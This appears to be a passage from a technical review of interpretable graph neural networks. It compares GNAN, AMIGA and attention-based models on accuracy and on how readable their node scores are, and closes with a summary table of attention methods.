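Evidence on GNAN's accuracy is mixed. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that it performed best or second best on nine of 13 tasks. But in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) measured a lower AUC for GNAN than for GIN on both Mutagenicity (0.75 against 0.87) and NCI1 (0.65 against 0.87).

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also object that GNAN's node scores mix in contributions from other nodes. Suppose node $u$ contributes 1, its neighbour $v$ contributes 0, and the distance function is 1 for a node itself and 0.5 for a neighbour. Summing what each node receives gives $u$ a score of 1 and $v$ a score of 0.5, although $v$'s own features contribute nothing. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues provide a formula that groups the same terms by source instead, which gives $u$ 1.5 and $v$ 0. Node scores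 can therefore mix contributions even in an additive model, but here regrouping the sum separates them exactly.

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a different additive model, AMIGA, which describes each node by its own features and the small recurring patterns it belongs to. On two artificial tasks, its AUC for finding the right nodes was 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.71 and 0.45 for GNAN. Its AUC on Mutagenicity was 0.83, closer to GIN's 0.87, but standard GNNs did better on most of the real datasets. Letting groups of features interact, as in *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (2025), can also improve accuracy, but it makes the effect of a single feature harder to see.

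Additive models can also include attention. The node-labelling model in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* applies GAT-style weights to functions of each neighbour's raw features, so every weight refers to one neighbour. On six datasets of hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes, it had the best average rank among 11 methods. On two of them, however, a network that ignored the connections was more accurate than every hypergraph model, and it is easier to combine good accuracy with readable weights when the connections matter little.

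The main ways of using attention compare as follows:

| Kind of attention | Accuracy | Computation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-level, scores from raw features | Limited if raw features don't show which nodes matter | About 27% of the full network if it keeps 30% of the nodes | Each weight refers to one node or edge |
| Input-level, scores from a GNN (such as GSAT) | Often close to an ordinary GNN | About double for GSAT | Each weight refers to one node or edge, but may encode the label |
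| Hidden-layer | Reportedly better, without a controlled comparison | About 76% if it drops nodes after the second of three layers | Each weight refers to a blended neighbourhood |
| Traced back to the input (GATT) | Unchanged | Full network plus a few matrix products | Scores refer to input edges, and predict effects well for GAT but poorly for GATv2 |
| Redesigned: Tikhonov layer | High on small artificial tasks | Up to seven times the example network, plus the Q-network | Exact for the final layer, but similar accuracy can come with opposite scores |
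| Redesigned: Concept Graph Convolutions | Similar to GCN and GAT where node features are informative | Probably little more than a GAT | Readable concepts, but blended neighbourhoods after the first layer |
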